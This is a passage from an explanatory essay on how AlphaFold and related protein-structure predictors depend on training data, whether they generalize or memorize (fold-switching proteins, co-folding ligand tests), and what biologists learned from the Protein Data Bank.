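Other explanations for the slowdown seem weaker to couteiral. One is that the PDB has grown slowly, but couteiral argues that companies with billions of dollars could have paid for more data. This argument is not very convincing, since money alone doesn't supply a crystal of every protein, and some of those companies have started to collect structures. Another explanation is the cost of training, but training is cheap by the AI industry's standards.

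Protein language models provide one test of the argument. They learn to fill in hidden amino acids in many millions of separate sequences. ESMFold predicts a structure from such a model's activations, without an alignment. If AlphaFold's accuracy depended on having an alignment when predicting, a program like ESMFold should do badly.

Protein language models do fairly well in practice. In early 2024, Jänes and Beltrao still recommended AlphaFold 2 with a carefully made alignment for predicting individual proteins, but they considered language models better for proteins without an alignment and for very large numbers of predictions. ESMFold2, the successor to ESMFold, has since predicted a billion structures, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026). The biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov found its predictions of interacting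 proteins impressive but not very surprising, because other recent models could do similar things.

This doesn't refute couteiral. A language model trains on sequences from many related proteins, and learning which positions vary together helps it fill in hidden amino acids. It may therefore have stored much of the information an alignment would provide. Programs like ESMFold show that a separate alignment is not essential, but they still learn from sequences that evolution produced.

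Designed proteins are a harder case for the argument because they have no ancestors and no coevolution, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts their structures well. Designers use it to discard sequences that are unlikely to fold as planned, and couteiral says this raised their success rate roughly tenfold within months.

Couteiral explains this by dividing prediction into two tasks, searching for plausible shapes and recognizing the best one. For natural proteins, coevolution narrows the search. Protein designers tend to choose regular, very stable folds, so the search is easy even without coevolution, and AlphaFold only has to recognize a good structure. This could also explain why AlphaFold 3 has helped design antibodies, where usually only a few loops have to be predicted.

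This explanation gives the PDB a larger role than the rest of the argument suggests. AlphaFold can't use coevolution to judge whether an invented protein's structure is a good one, so it must have learned to do this largely from measured structures. This skill is close to ranking candidate structures, which OpenFold learned slowly, so the experiments with small samples don't show how many structures it takes to learn. For natural proteins with many relatives, the sequences probably did more than the structures to set AlphaFold 2 apart from earlier programs, and it needed only a modest, varied set of structures to make use of them. The structures matter more when the sequences are uninformative.

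### More structures for antibodies

Antibodies are a good place to look for the benefit of extra structures. They bind their targets, called antigens, with loops whose sequences the immune system shuffles and mutates within an animal's lifetime, so an antibody and its antigen lack the long shared history that produces coevolution.

*Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* (Yin and Pierce, 2024) compared two versions of AlphaFold 2 adapted for protein complexes. Version 2.2 had trained on structures released by April 2018, and version 2.3 on structures released by September 2021, which gave it about 30% more data. For 41 antibody-antigen complexes newer than both training sets, the top-ranked prediction was close to the measured structure 23% of the time with version 2.2 and 36% with version 2.3.

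The extra structures may not account for all of this improvement. DeepMind had also trained version 2.3 on larger sections of each complex and allowed it up to 20 rounds of recycling instead of 3. Yin and Pierce ruled out recycling as the main cause, because version 2.3 did just as well when they limited it to 3 rounds. They could not separate the effect of the new data from the effects of the other changes in training. The improvement also amounts to only about five complexes.

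AFsample, which used no new structures, helped even more. It runs AlphaFold many times with random parts of the network switched off, then picks the prediction with the highest confidence score. On 37 of the complexes, it succeeded in 51% of cases, compared with 35% for version 2.3 used normally. AlphaFold could evidently produce and recognize many of the right answers but needed more than a few attempts to find them. This fits couteiral's distinction between searching and recognizing, and it shows that a low success rate doesn't always mean data is missing.

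Alignments also mattered. Yin and Pierce gave AlphaFold the measured shapes of the antibody and the antigen separately, so it only had to fit them together. Accuracy still fell noticeably when they removed the alignments, which probably contained no direct coevolution between antibody and antigen.

### Drug companies combine their structures

The clearest evidence that more structures help comes from the pharmaceutical industry. The PDB has few examples of the complexes that drug designers care about most. Of its more than 240,000 structures, about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, a page from Apheris, the company that coordinates the project. Drug companies have thousands more but keep them secret. John Karanicolas of AbbVie told *Nature*, in a report excerpted by Human Progress, that the companies had exactly the data the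 PDB lacked.

Five companies, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, trained a model on these structures without showing them to one another. They started with OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 that had already been trained on public data. They used federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns an updated model. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the copies synchronized every ten steps and the companies used 80 graphics processors for nearly a month. The companies also had to agree on a common format and quality standard for their structures, as the PDB's depositors had done decades earlier.

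The companies contributed 20,167 structures and tested the resulting model on another 1,056 they had held back. According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the share of predictions with an accurate interface between protein and drug rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share that placed the drug within 2 Å of its measured position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The shared model was 10 to 11 percentage points ahead of the best public model on both measures, and it beat every model trained on one company's structures alone.

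These are large gains for a collection less than a tenth the size of the PDB. In the OpenFold experiments, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 132,000 chains had raised the early score by only about 0.02. The two measures are not comparable, but the contrast makes sense. Most of the added PDB chains were more examples of a problem that alignments already made easier. The private structures showed how drug-like molecules bind, which the public data and the sequences mostly did not.

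The test somewhat favored the new model. The held-back structures came from the same five companies, so they probably resembled the training structures more than another company's would. Outside researchers cannot check this, because the structures are private and the model belongs to the participants. Apheris also sells the technology. The network now has nine members, and four companies are training another model, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule binds.

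Isomorphic Labs may have found a way to improve predictions with less reliance on new data. In 2026, it announced IsoDDE, a private model. According to couteiral, it roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the academic group behind OpenFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE's results on molecules very unlike the training data suggested "something pretty novel." The company has published too little for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's design and how much from private data.

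### OpenBind

OpenBind is trying to produce similar data in public. It is a British-led consortium based at Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron near Oxford, with £8 million from the UK government, according to Cherwell (2026). Its laboratories use robots to soak protein crystals in candidate molecules, determine the resulting structures by X-ray crystallography and measure how tightly the molecules bind. Unlike the PDB's founders, OpenBind's organizers are collecting structures specifically to train AI models.

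OpenBind's first release came out in May 2026. University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) reports 925 observations of binding from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them. All the compounds bind to one viral protein, according to University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). Hundreds of structures of one protein would be nearly useless for learning folds, but they could be just what a model needs to learn about drugs, because they show how small changes in a molecule affect its position and how strongly it binds.

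OpenBind released a first model, OpenBind-0, alongside the data. According to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenBind Online*, the model uses OpenFold3's architecture and adds a procedure that steers predictions away from chemically impossible arrangements. pharmaphorum's *OpenBind unveils its first AI model for drug discovery* reported that a more general model, OpenBind v1, would follow around the end of May. The value of OpenBind's approach is still unclear, because data on a single protein cannot show how much a model's predictions would improve for other proteins.

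Couteiral says OpenBind aims to produce a couple of thousand new complexes a week at full capacity. At that rate, it would take less than three months to match the roughly 21,000 structures that all the world's laboratories submitted to the PDB in 2025. It would also be working more than fifty times as fast as it did for its first release, which took about seven months. Another partnership, LIGAND-AI, is putting more emphasis on variety. Its 18 partners, led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, will study how molecules bind to thousands of different proteins and release the data openly, according to EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data*.

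## Did AlphaFold learn rules or remember examples?

The extra structures that helped AlphaFold's successors most were those showing how drugs bind, which related sequences reveal little about. The networks could have learned general rules from these structures about how molecules fit together, or they could have gained more examples to copy. The difference affects how complete a training collection has to be, because rules can extend to cases the collection lacks, while copying requires it to contain something similar.

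### Ranking structures without an alignment

If Anfinsen was right that a protein settles into the structure with the lowest free energy, a useful rule would be a score that is best for the protein's real structure. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 had learned such a score. In their account, the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and its later layers improve that shape according to the score. They call the score an energy function, although it is not a literal free energy.

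To test the idea, they removed the alignment and had AlphaFold 2 judge candidate structures, known as decoys. They entered the target's sequence as usual and put one decoy in the place meant for a template. They also blanked out the decoy's own sequence and most of its side groups, because AlphaFold had been overconfident about decoys whose sequences resembled the target's. They then gave each decoy the score

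pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

The TM-score measures how similar two structures are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold's output moved away from the decoy. pLDDT is the network's usual confidence score, and pTM is its prediction of the output's TM-score against the real structure.

Roney and Ovchinnikov ran this test on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys. The average rank correlation between AlphaFold's score and the decoys' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed to estimate the accuracy of structures, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. AlphaFold could recognize good structures that it could not find without a decoy or an alignment. Its top-ranked decoys had an average TM-score of 0.933, while its predictions for the same proteins with neither input averaged 0.408.

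AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on many of the 133 proteins, so memorization could explain part of this result. A second test makes that less likely. Roney and Ovchinnikov used proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, which were newer than the training data, and took the 150 best predictions that automated servers had submitted for each. AlphaFold 2 chose among these predictions better than any of the ranking methods entered in the contest.

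If AlphaFold's main difficulty without an alignment is the search, a better search should help. Roney and Ovchinnikov linked two copies of the network, one to produce candidate structures and the other to score them. They repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. For 50 of 123 proteins, the TM-score rose by more than 0.1 compared with an ordinary run without an alignment. In other cases the search got stuck on a wrong structure.

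The learned score may be accurate only for shapes close to a stable structure. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlated with how tightly various proteins bind to the protein LC8, but concludes that AlphaFold's energy function probably resembles the natural one only near the energy minima. This would fit the earlier test on the protein G domain, in which AlphaFold predicted the normal fold despite severely destabilizing mutations, because a score could identify the best folded shape without indicating whether that shape is more stable than an unfolded chain.

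### What designed proteins show

Designed proteins have no evolutionary relatives, so AlphaFold's success with them also suggests that it learned more than how to read an alignment. Couteiral describes a similar result from a study of designed antibodies, where AlphaFold 3's confidence score separated working designs from failures with an AUROC of 0.86. This means that a randomly chosen working design would score higher than a randomly chosen failure 86% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

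However, a protein without ancestors can still look like proteins in the PDB, which has plenty of the regular shapes that designers prefer. According to couteiral, in design competitions run by the company Adaptyv, the strongest predictor of whether a designed protein would bind its target was its similarity to known structures. Designed proteins therefore show that AlphaFold can work without coevolution, but it may still rely on familiar shapes.

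### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins are a harder test. They switch between two quite different structures, often when they bind a partner or conditions change. If AlphaFold had learned the energies that govern folding, it should predict both structures, including ones that were not in its training data.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested this on 92 fold-switching proteins. Both folds of every protein were in OpenFold's training set, so they were probably in AlphaFold 2's as well. The researchers counted a method as successful on a protein if its predictions included both folds, each with a TM-score above 0.6 over the part of the chain that changes.

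| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, single-chain version | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Even with more than 280,000 predictions, the methods together found both folds for only 35% of the proteins. Missing information doesn't fully explain this, because an earlier analysis had found signs of both folds in the alignments for 56 of the proteins, and AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of those. The low success rate is evidence that AlphaFold didn't learn folding energies well, but it isn't evidence that it memorized structures, because a network that simply recalled its training data should have done better.

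Chakravarty and colleagues then tested AlphaFold on seven proteins whose second structures were not in the training data. Roughly 280,000 more predictions produced a success for only one of the seven proteins (14%). Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control gene activity, and the successful prediction was for the relative with the switching region most similar to RfaH's. Another of the seven, BCCIPα, isn't known to switch folds, but its measured structure is completely different from that of BCCIPβ, a protein whose sequence is 80% identical. AlphaFold predicted BCCIPβ's structure for BCCIPα.

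Seven proteins are too few to establish that the difference between 35% and 14% is real. If the true success rate outside the training data were also 35%, a sample of seven would have one success or none about 23% of the time.

RfaH provides better evidence of memory. One end of the protein is a bundle of helices when RfaH is inactive and a sheet when it is active. The alignment favored the sheet, and AlphaFold 2 predicted a sheet on its first pass, but the prediction changed to helices as the network recycled its results. Chakravarty and colleagues then entered the sequence of this region alone, with no alignment and no recycling. All 25 predictions were helical, although the isolated region forms a sheet in the laboratory. The most likely source of the helices is the structure of inactive RfaH in the training data, since the network had no alignment in this test and a correct rule for the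 isolated region would have produced a sheet.

The immune protein XCL1 is a less clear case. None of the methods predicted its paired form from an alignment, but AlphaFold 2 predicted it correctly from the sequence alone. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute this to memory too, but a learned rule could also produce a correct prediction from a single sequence. RfaH is more convincing evidence of memory because the prediction there was wrong in a revealing way.

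Chakravarty and colleagues also repeated Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test, using the two folds of each of 76 proteins as the candidates. AlphaFold 2 ranked the more stable fold higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Roney and Ovchinnikov's decoys ranged from good to bad, while both folds of a fold switcher are real structures and may differ only slightly in energy. AlphaFold's learned score seems accurate enough to rule out a poor structure but not to choose between two good ones.

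### Retraining without the second fold

A more direct test of memory is to train the same kind of network without the structures it may have memorized. Bryant and Noé had already trained such a network, CFold, which uses AlphaFold 2's design and learned from more than 50,000 structures. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested it on eight fold switchers. CFold's training set contained both folds of one of these proteins and only one fold of each of the others. The original AlphaFold 2 had predicted both folds for seven of the eight.

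With full alignments, CFold predicted all nine of the structures in its training set and none of the other seven. Schafer and Porter then varied the alignments and generated between 1,300 and 4,300 structures per protein. This produced one of the seven, the fold of a protein that helps run the daily clock of certain bacteria. They counted a TM-score of 0.6 or more as a success. At the stricter threshold of 0.8, which Bryant and Noé had used, CFold predicted none of the seven.

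CFold also predicted fold switches that don't happen. It predicted both protein G's fold and the three-helix bundle for each of GA98 and GB98, the designed proteins that differ at a single position and take one fold each. A close variant of GB98 does switch between the two folds, and CFold's training data included both of the variant's structures. CFold apparently applied what it had learned about that variant to GA98 and GB98.

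Schafer and Porter conclude that AlphaFold 2 succeeds with these proteins largely because it trained on the answers. They doubt the alternative explanation, that its larger training set taught it broader rules than CFold learned, because OpenFold performed almost as well with 10,000 chains as with the whole archive. But those short training runs are weak evidence about a task this difficult. Retraining AlphaFold 2 on everything except the missing folds would show which explanation is right, but it would take a lot of computing.

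The problem goes beyond fold switchers. CASP16, the 2024 round of the contest, included ten targets that each had several distinct shapes. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the assessors counted five of them as partial successes. Only one prediction gave an accurate structure for a previously unknown shape, and the PDB already contained distant relatives of that protein in a similar state.

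### Adding drugs and other molecules

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 also have to place ligands, the small molecules that bind to a protein. AlphaFold 2's rigid triangles fit only amino acids, so AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model instead. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. This works for any kind of molecule, so engineers could train the network on nearly everything in the PDB.

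In an early test on PoseBusters, a standard set of protein-ligand complexes, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier program that also had to find the binding site. When researchers specified the site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, while AutoDock Vina, a conventional physics-based program, reached about 60%.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether these results reflected knowledge of the forces between atoms. They began with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 amino acids in the binding site to glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side groups that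 held the ATP. All four models they tested, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, still placed ATP in much the same position.

They then changed the same amino acids to phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the site and leave no room for ATP. Some models moved the ATP a little, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept it entirely in the site. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

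All four models had trained on the CDK2 complex, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on an inhibitor bound to the enzyme MEK1, a complex not in the training data. Three of the four models predicted the normal complex correctly, and all three barely moved the inhibitor after each change. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Whichever change they made, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position.

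The expected answers in these tests came from chemical reasoning, not from experiments on the altered proteins. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it would not bind. But a model that calculated forces should not leave a ligand inside a site packed with other atoms. The rest of the protein was unchanged, and it probably still resembled the many similar enzymes in the training data closely enough for the models to place the ligand in its usual position.

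The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a sugar, which made it bulkier and removed the hydrogen bonds that held it in place. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its site after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 hardly moved it.

### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

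Altered proteins are artificial, so researchers also need to know whether copying affects predictions for real complexes. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced Runs N' Poses, a collection of 2,600 complexes that the PDB released after September 2021, when the training data for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix ended.

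For each complex, they searched the training data for the most similar one. They measured similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two had in common by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matched and the ligands overlapped by 50%, the similarity was 40%. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its measured position and the contacts between protein and ligand scored above 0.8 on a version of lDDT.

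All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. They usually found the right pocket even when their predictions failed. In complexes with a similarity of only 30–40%, the closest training protein shared, on average, more than 60% of the sequence and more than 80% of the pocket. The models' main difficulty was placing ligands that bound to familiar pockets in unfamiliar ways.

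The models did better on ligands with more than 100 close analogs in the training data, mainly the building blocks of proteins and DNA and the helper molecules that many enzymes use. These ligands accounted for most of the successes at low similarity. Škrinjar and colleagues infer that the models memorize partly because the training data contains too few examples of each drug-like molecule in different pockets.

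More PDB data did not solve the problem. Boltz-2 had trained on the PDB up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. More of the test complexes now resembled something in the training data, but Boltz-2 did not seem any better at the ones that remained unfamiliar. The drug companies that pooled their structures may have benefited partly because the added data probably also made many of their test structures more familiar.

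Another comparison, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, also found that co-folding models generally beat older methods but had trouble with new binding positions. It found that AlphaFold 3 depended heavily on good alignments of the protein, while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 did not.

### A test on hundreds of unpublished structures

A study of a single viral protein seems to contradict these results. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) measured the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that drug designers hope to block. Nobody had published these structures, and 489 were clear enough to use as a test. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions. Boltz-2 placed 53% that closely, and DOCK3.7,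 a conventional program, placed 40%.

AlphaFold 3's accuracy in placing a ligand had no meaningful relation to how closely the ligand resembled the most similar one in its training data. It placed some molecules very unlike any in that data to within 1 Å. For these ligands, AlphaFold 3 wasn't simply copying the position of a similar molecule.

But Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared where the ligands sat in the pocket. All 551 ligands bind to the same site, and many make the same few contacts with it. The training data already contained complexes of Mac1 with other ligands, as many as 326 from this group alone, so a new molecule could bind in a familiar way. AlphaFold 3 may have gone beyond copying by learning which contacts ligands tend to make in this pocket and applying that to new molecules, without learning a general theory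 of binding.

AlphaFold 3 did much worse when the protein itself changed shape. In 19 of the structures, a stretch of the backbone had flipped, and AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of these flips. In another 20, a loop had moved by about 8 Å, and it predicted none of these shifts. It also predicted eight flips that had not occurred. Kim and colleagues note that contacts within the crystal may have helped stabilize some of the unusual shapes.

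The CASP16 results for drug design were similar. Two pharmaceutical companies supplied unpublished complexes of four proteins, and AlphaFold 3 outperformed every participating group, with a median error just over 1 Å. The organizers think chemists would need an error below about 1 Å to choose their next compound, so roughly half of the predictions were good enough. They also caution that the PDB already had complexes of these proteins and fragments of many of the ligands. They expected some progress by the next round, CASP17 in 2026, from new data and from combining neural networks with physics.

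Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE might generalize further beyond its training data, but its reported gains on the most unfamiliar cases come from the company's own tests. Couteiral considers it an incremental improvement and says the company hints that the design is still close to AlphaFold 3's. If Isomorphic trained the model on private structures, a complex unlike those in the PDB may still resemble something in IsoDDE's training data.

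### Where AlphaFold generalizes and where it copies

AlphaFold 2 generalizes best to single proteins with one stable fold and many known relatives. OpenFold, which has the same design, predicted folds that were missing from its training data, which copying whole structures cannot explain. The ranking tests suggest that AlphaFold 2 also learned a fairly general score for how well a sequence fits a structure.

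Copying is more likely when the correct answer is an exception to a common pattern, such as a protein's second fold or a binding site that no longer works. Most of the input still resembles the usual case, so the network produces the usual answer. Co-folding models fall between learning rules and copying, because they can often place a new molecule in a well-studied pocket but are less reliable when it binds in a new way.

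These limits depend partly on the amount of training data. The PDB has far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins, and added only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. At CASP16, neural networks were no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and almost every prediction was poor unless the archive contained a related structure. RNA structures may also be harder to predict, but the organizers think the lack of data is the more likely reason.

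A high confidence score does not rule out copying. Among complexes that AlphaFold 3 predicted with confidence above 80, Masters and colleagues found that between 42% and 52% of the ligands kept their original positions after the binding site had changed, compared with 78% for the normal proteins. For fold switchers, selecting confident predictions increased the share of wrong structures. About 30% of all AF-cluster's structures matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked structures.

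Testing a model on newer structures is not enough either, because a new entry in the PDB may closely resemble an old one. Researchers often exclude test proteins that share more than 40% of their sequence with a training protein. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this rule misses many related proteins with the same fold, pocket and ligand position. A better check is to plot accuracy against similarity to the nearest training example, using a similarity measure that suits the task. If accuracy drops steeply as similarity falls, the model probably depends on close examples.

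Researchers who can run a model can also change its input in a way that should change the right answer, as Masters and colleagues did. Retraining without selected examples, as in the OpenFold and CFold experiments, takes more computation but provides the most direct evidence.

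## What did people learn from the archive and from AlphaFold?

People had been learning from the PDB for nearly fifty years before DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on it. Crystallographers reused its structures, and many other biologists looked up entries to find out how particular proteins work. Whether the archive has been most useful as training data depends on how AlphaFold compares with what people learned from it over those decades.

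### Reading a mechanism off one structure

The cancer drug sotorasib shows how much a person can learn from a single entry. Its target, KRAS, is a protein that relays growth signals. KRAS is on when it holds a small molecule called GTP, and it switches off by cutting a phosphate group off the GTP, leaving GDP. Position 12 of the protein chain is next to where the cut happens. The amino acid there is normally glycine, whose side group is a single hydrogen atom, and there is little room for anything larger. Mutations that put a larger one there hinder the cut, so KRAS stays on too long and cells keep dividing.

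For years, drug designers considered KRAS and its relatives impossible to target. But one common mutant has cysteine at position 12, and cysteine's side group ends in a reactive sulfur atom. A structure in the PDB shows the drug sotorasib bonded to that sulfur while KRAS holds GDP. From this, a chemist can work out that the drug traps KRAS in its off state. The chemist can also work out that the drug spares normal KRAS, which has glycine at position 12, and will fail against mutants with aspartate there, because neither amino acid has a sulfur to bond with. The structure doesn't show whether the cysteine mutant still switches off often enough for the drug to bind it, so other experiments had to establish that it does.

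### Comparing structures

An explanation like this takes one or two structures and a lot of chemistry, but biologists needed many more structures to learn that evolution keeps reusing the same folds. After they sorted known structures by shape, finding a familiar fold in an unfamiliar protein could reveal its distant relatives, and sometimes suggest its function, even when the sequences no longer looked alike.

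Theorists also tried to explain the patterns. *Protein folding – seeing is deceiving*, an essay from 2021, describes how Banavar and colleagues derived the building blocks of proteins from first principles, without referring to any particular sequence or adjusting any parameters. This resembles how Newton's theory explained Kepler's laws, though the work explains only the building blocks and not which fold a given sequence adopts.

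People used some structures in the archive much more than others. By January 2023, other researchers had cited the papers behind about three-quarters of the structures at least once. The papers behind 85 structures had more than 1,000 citations each. The paper behind the most cited structure, which shows DNA wound around a core of proteins, had more than 4,500.

### New drugs and their targets

In *How Structural Biologists and the Protein Data Bank Contributed to … New Drug Approvals*, Westbrook and Burley (2018) tried to measure the archive's value to medicine by studying the 210 new drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2016, 94% of which had known molecular targets. They searched the PDB for structures that contained a target, a drug or both, and found 5,914, which covered 88% of the drugs. More than half of these structures had been public for over ten years when the drug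 was approved.

Coverage varied by disease. A summary from RCSB PDB lists structures for 55 of the 59 cancer drugs but only 16 of the 21 cardiovascular drugs. According to RCSB PDB, a follow-up by Burley, Wu-Wu and colleagues (2024), *Impact of structural biology and the Protein Data Bank on US FDA new drug approvals*, found that open access to the archive helped with all 34 of the protein-targeted, small-molecule cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2023.

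These figures show that structures were available, not that chemists needed them. The archive covers so many medically important proteins that it would include the targets of most new drugs even if nobody had used those structures. A better test would compare projects that had a structure early on with similar projects that didn't. Burley works for the PDB, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. The same group estimated that structure-guided design helped produce more than 70% of 171 small-molecule drugs, which comes closer to measuring use.

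The counts could also be too low. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank on small-molecule drug discovery and development* notes that companies often publish their structures years late or not at all, and calls the public record "just the tip of the iceberg." More than 50,000 patents and patent applications worldwide referred to the PDB in 2016.

Even if structures made a real difference to only some of these drugs, the archive was already very valuable before AlphaFold 2 existed. Drug research and AlphaFold's training also benefited from different contents. DeepMind's engineers had to reduce the influence of near-duplicate structures in training, but a chemist comparing dozens of molecules bound to one protein wants those near-duplicates.

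### Was the problem solved?

AlphaFold 2 could supply far more structures, but biologists disagreed about what else it had achieved. John Moult called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020, and Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) called it solved, without the qualifier, in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*. Peter Moore and three other structural biologists replied in *Science* in February 2022 that the protein-folding problem was not yet solved.

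They objected partly because of accuracy, estimating that AlphaFold's best predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures with a resolution no better than 4 Å. At that resolution, researchers can follow the path of the chain but can't reliably see the contacts between atoms that explain how an enzyme works or a drug binds. They also pointed out that one sequence can take several shapes. Even perfect predictions would not have satisfied them, because, like Chen and colleagues, they wanted a solution based on physics and chemistry.

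In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, Helliwell tested AlphaFold's claimed accuracy on a sheep liver enzyme he had studied as a doctoral student in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold's prediction for the human version and adjusted it to fit X-ray data from the sheep version at 2 Å resolution. The R factor, which measures the misfit between model and data, settled at 21%, a normal value for a finished structure. The calculation also revealed a sulfate ion that AlphaFold had not predicted. Helliwell thought such a prediction could have saved him about a year of his doctorate.

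This test shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but it doesn't refute Moore's estimate. The adjustment moved the atoms to fit the data, so the 21% describes the corrected model, not the original prediction. AlphaFold had also probably trained on the sheep enzyme's structure, which was published in 1995. Helliwell agreed with Moore on the larger point, writing that biologists could claim to have solved structure and dynamics only when prediction programs included realistic forces.

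Others accepted the word "solved" and set a new goal. BioXFEL's *Structural biology is solved* (2022), a summary of an article by Ourmazd and colleagues, proposes that biologists now try to read a protein's mechanism and function directly from its sequence. This would require a new archive of the paths that proteins follow as they move between shapes. Folding@home, a distributed-computing project that simulates protein motion, replied to DeepMind that the question of how proteins reach their shapes was still unsolved.

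### Do the programs fold proteins the way nature does?

A prediction program passes through many intermediate structures on its way to the final one. If these resembled the stages of real folding, biologists could learn about folding by watching the program work. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested this on 170 proteins whose folding had been studied in the laboratory. (Carlos Outeiral also writes as couteiral.)

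In experiments, 90 of the proteins fold in a single step, and the other 80 pause at one or more intermediate shapes. Outeiral and colleagues altered seven programs to save their intermediate structures and ran most of them 200 times on each protein. They recorded when each pair of neighboring helices or strands came together, and classified a run as single-step folding if all the pairs formed at about the same time, or as multistep if they formed in separate bursts.

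For comparison, they made the same classification from chain length alone. They also checked, for 11 proteins with known intermediates, whether the programs put the right pieces in contact at the intermediate stage. The evidence on intermediates came from hydrogen–deuterium exchange, in which a protein sits in heavy water and the parts that have not yet folded swap their hydrogen atoms for deuterium faster than the rest.

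| Method | Single-step or multistep (AUROC) | Contacts in the intermediate (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length | 0.739 | – |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.669 | 0.453 |
| EVfold | 0.658 | 0.540 |
| trRosetta | 0.631 | 0.534 |
| DMPfold | 0.622 | 0.489 |
| RaptorX | 0.602 | 0.495 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.502 |

The other two programs, Rosetta and SAINT2, were too slow for 200 runs. With 10 runs per protein, they scored 0.560 and 0.608 on the first test. All seven programs beat guessing on that test, so they captured something about folding, but counting a protein's amino acids worked better. On the second test, only EVfold was significantly better than guessing. EVfold works from the contacts in a Potts model and uses no neural network.

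DeepMind supplied one AlphaFold 2 run for each protein. AlphaFold 2 classified about 61% of the proteins correctly, averaged over the two groups. Using chain length instead classified 66% correctly. AlphaFold 2 did poorly on intermediates. Outeiral and colleagues found that, for seven of nine proteins, only about a tenth of the contacts found in either the prediction or the experiment were found in both. Even the best programs, including AlphaFold 2, produced severe clashes between atoms in 30–40% of their intermediate structures.

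They also compared the runs with the measured folding speeds of 79 single-step proteins. Slower proteins tended to fold later in AlphaFold 2's runs, as expected, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Chain length again predicted folding speed better than the runs did. It also did better than contact order, a rule that people had found by studying known structures. According to this rule, a protein folds more slowly when the amino acids that touch are far apart along the chain. Plaxco, Simons and Baker had reported a strong correlation in 1998, but the new data set was six times as large, and the result on it shows that regularities people find in a catalog can also fail on new data.

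The study's title claims more than these tests can establish. AlphaFold's engineers didn't design it to follow a natural folding route. A program could recognize stable final structures while searching for them in an unnatural way, and Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking tests suggest that AlphaFold 2 does. The experiments are also imperfect, because folding depends on temperature and other conditions, and researchers still disagree about how some of these proteins fold. But the results show that biologists can't treat AlphaFold's intermediate structures as a record of how a protein folds.

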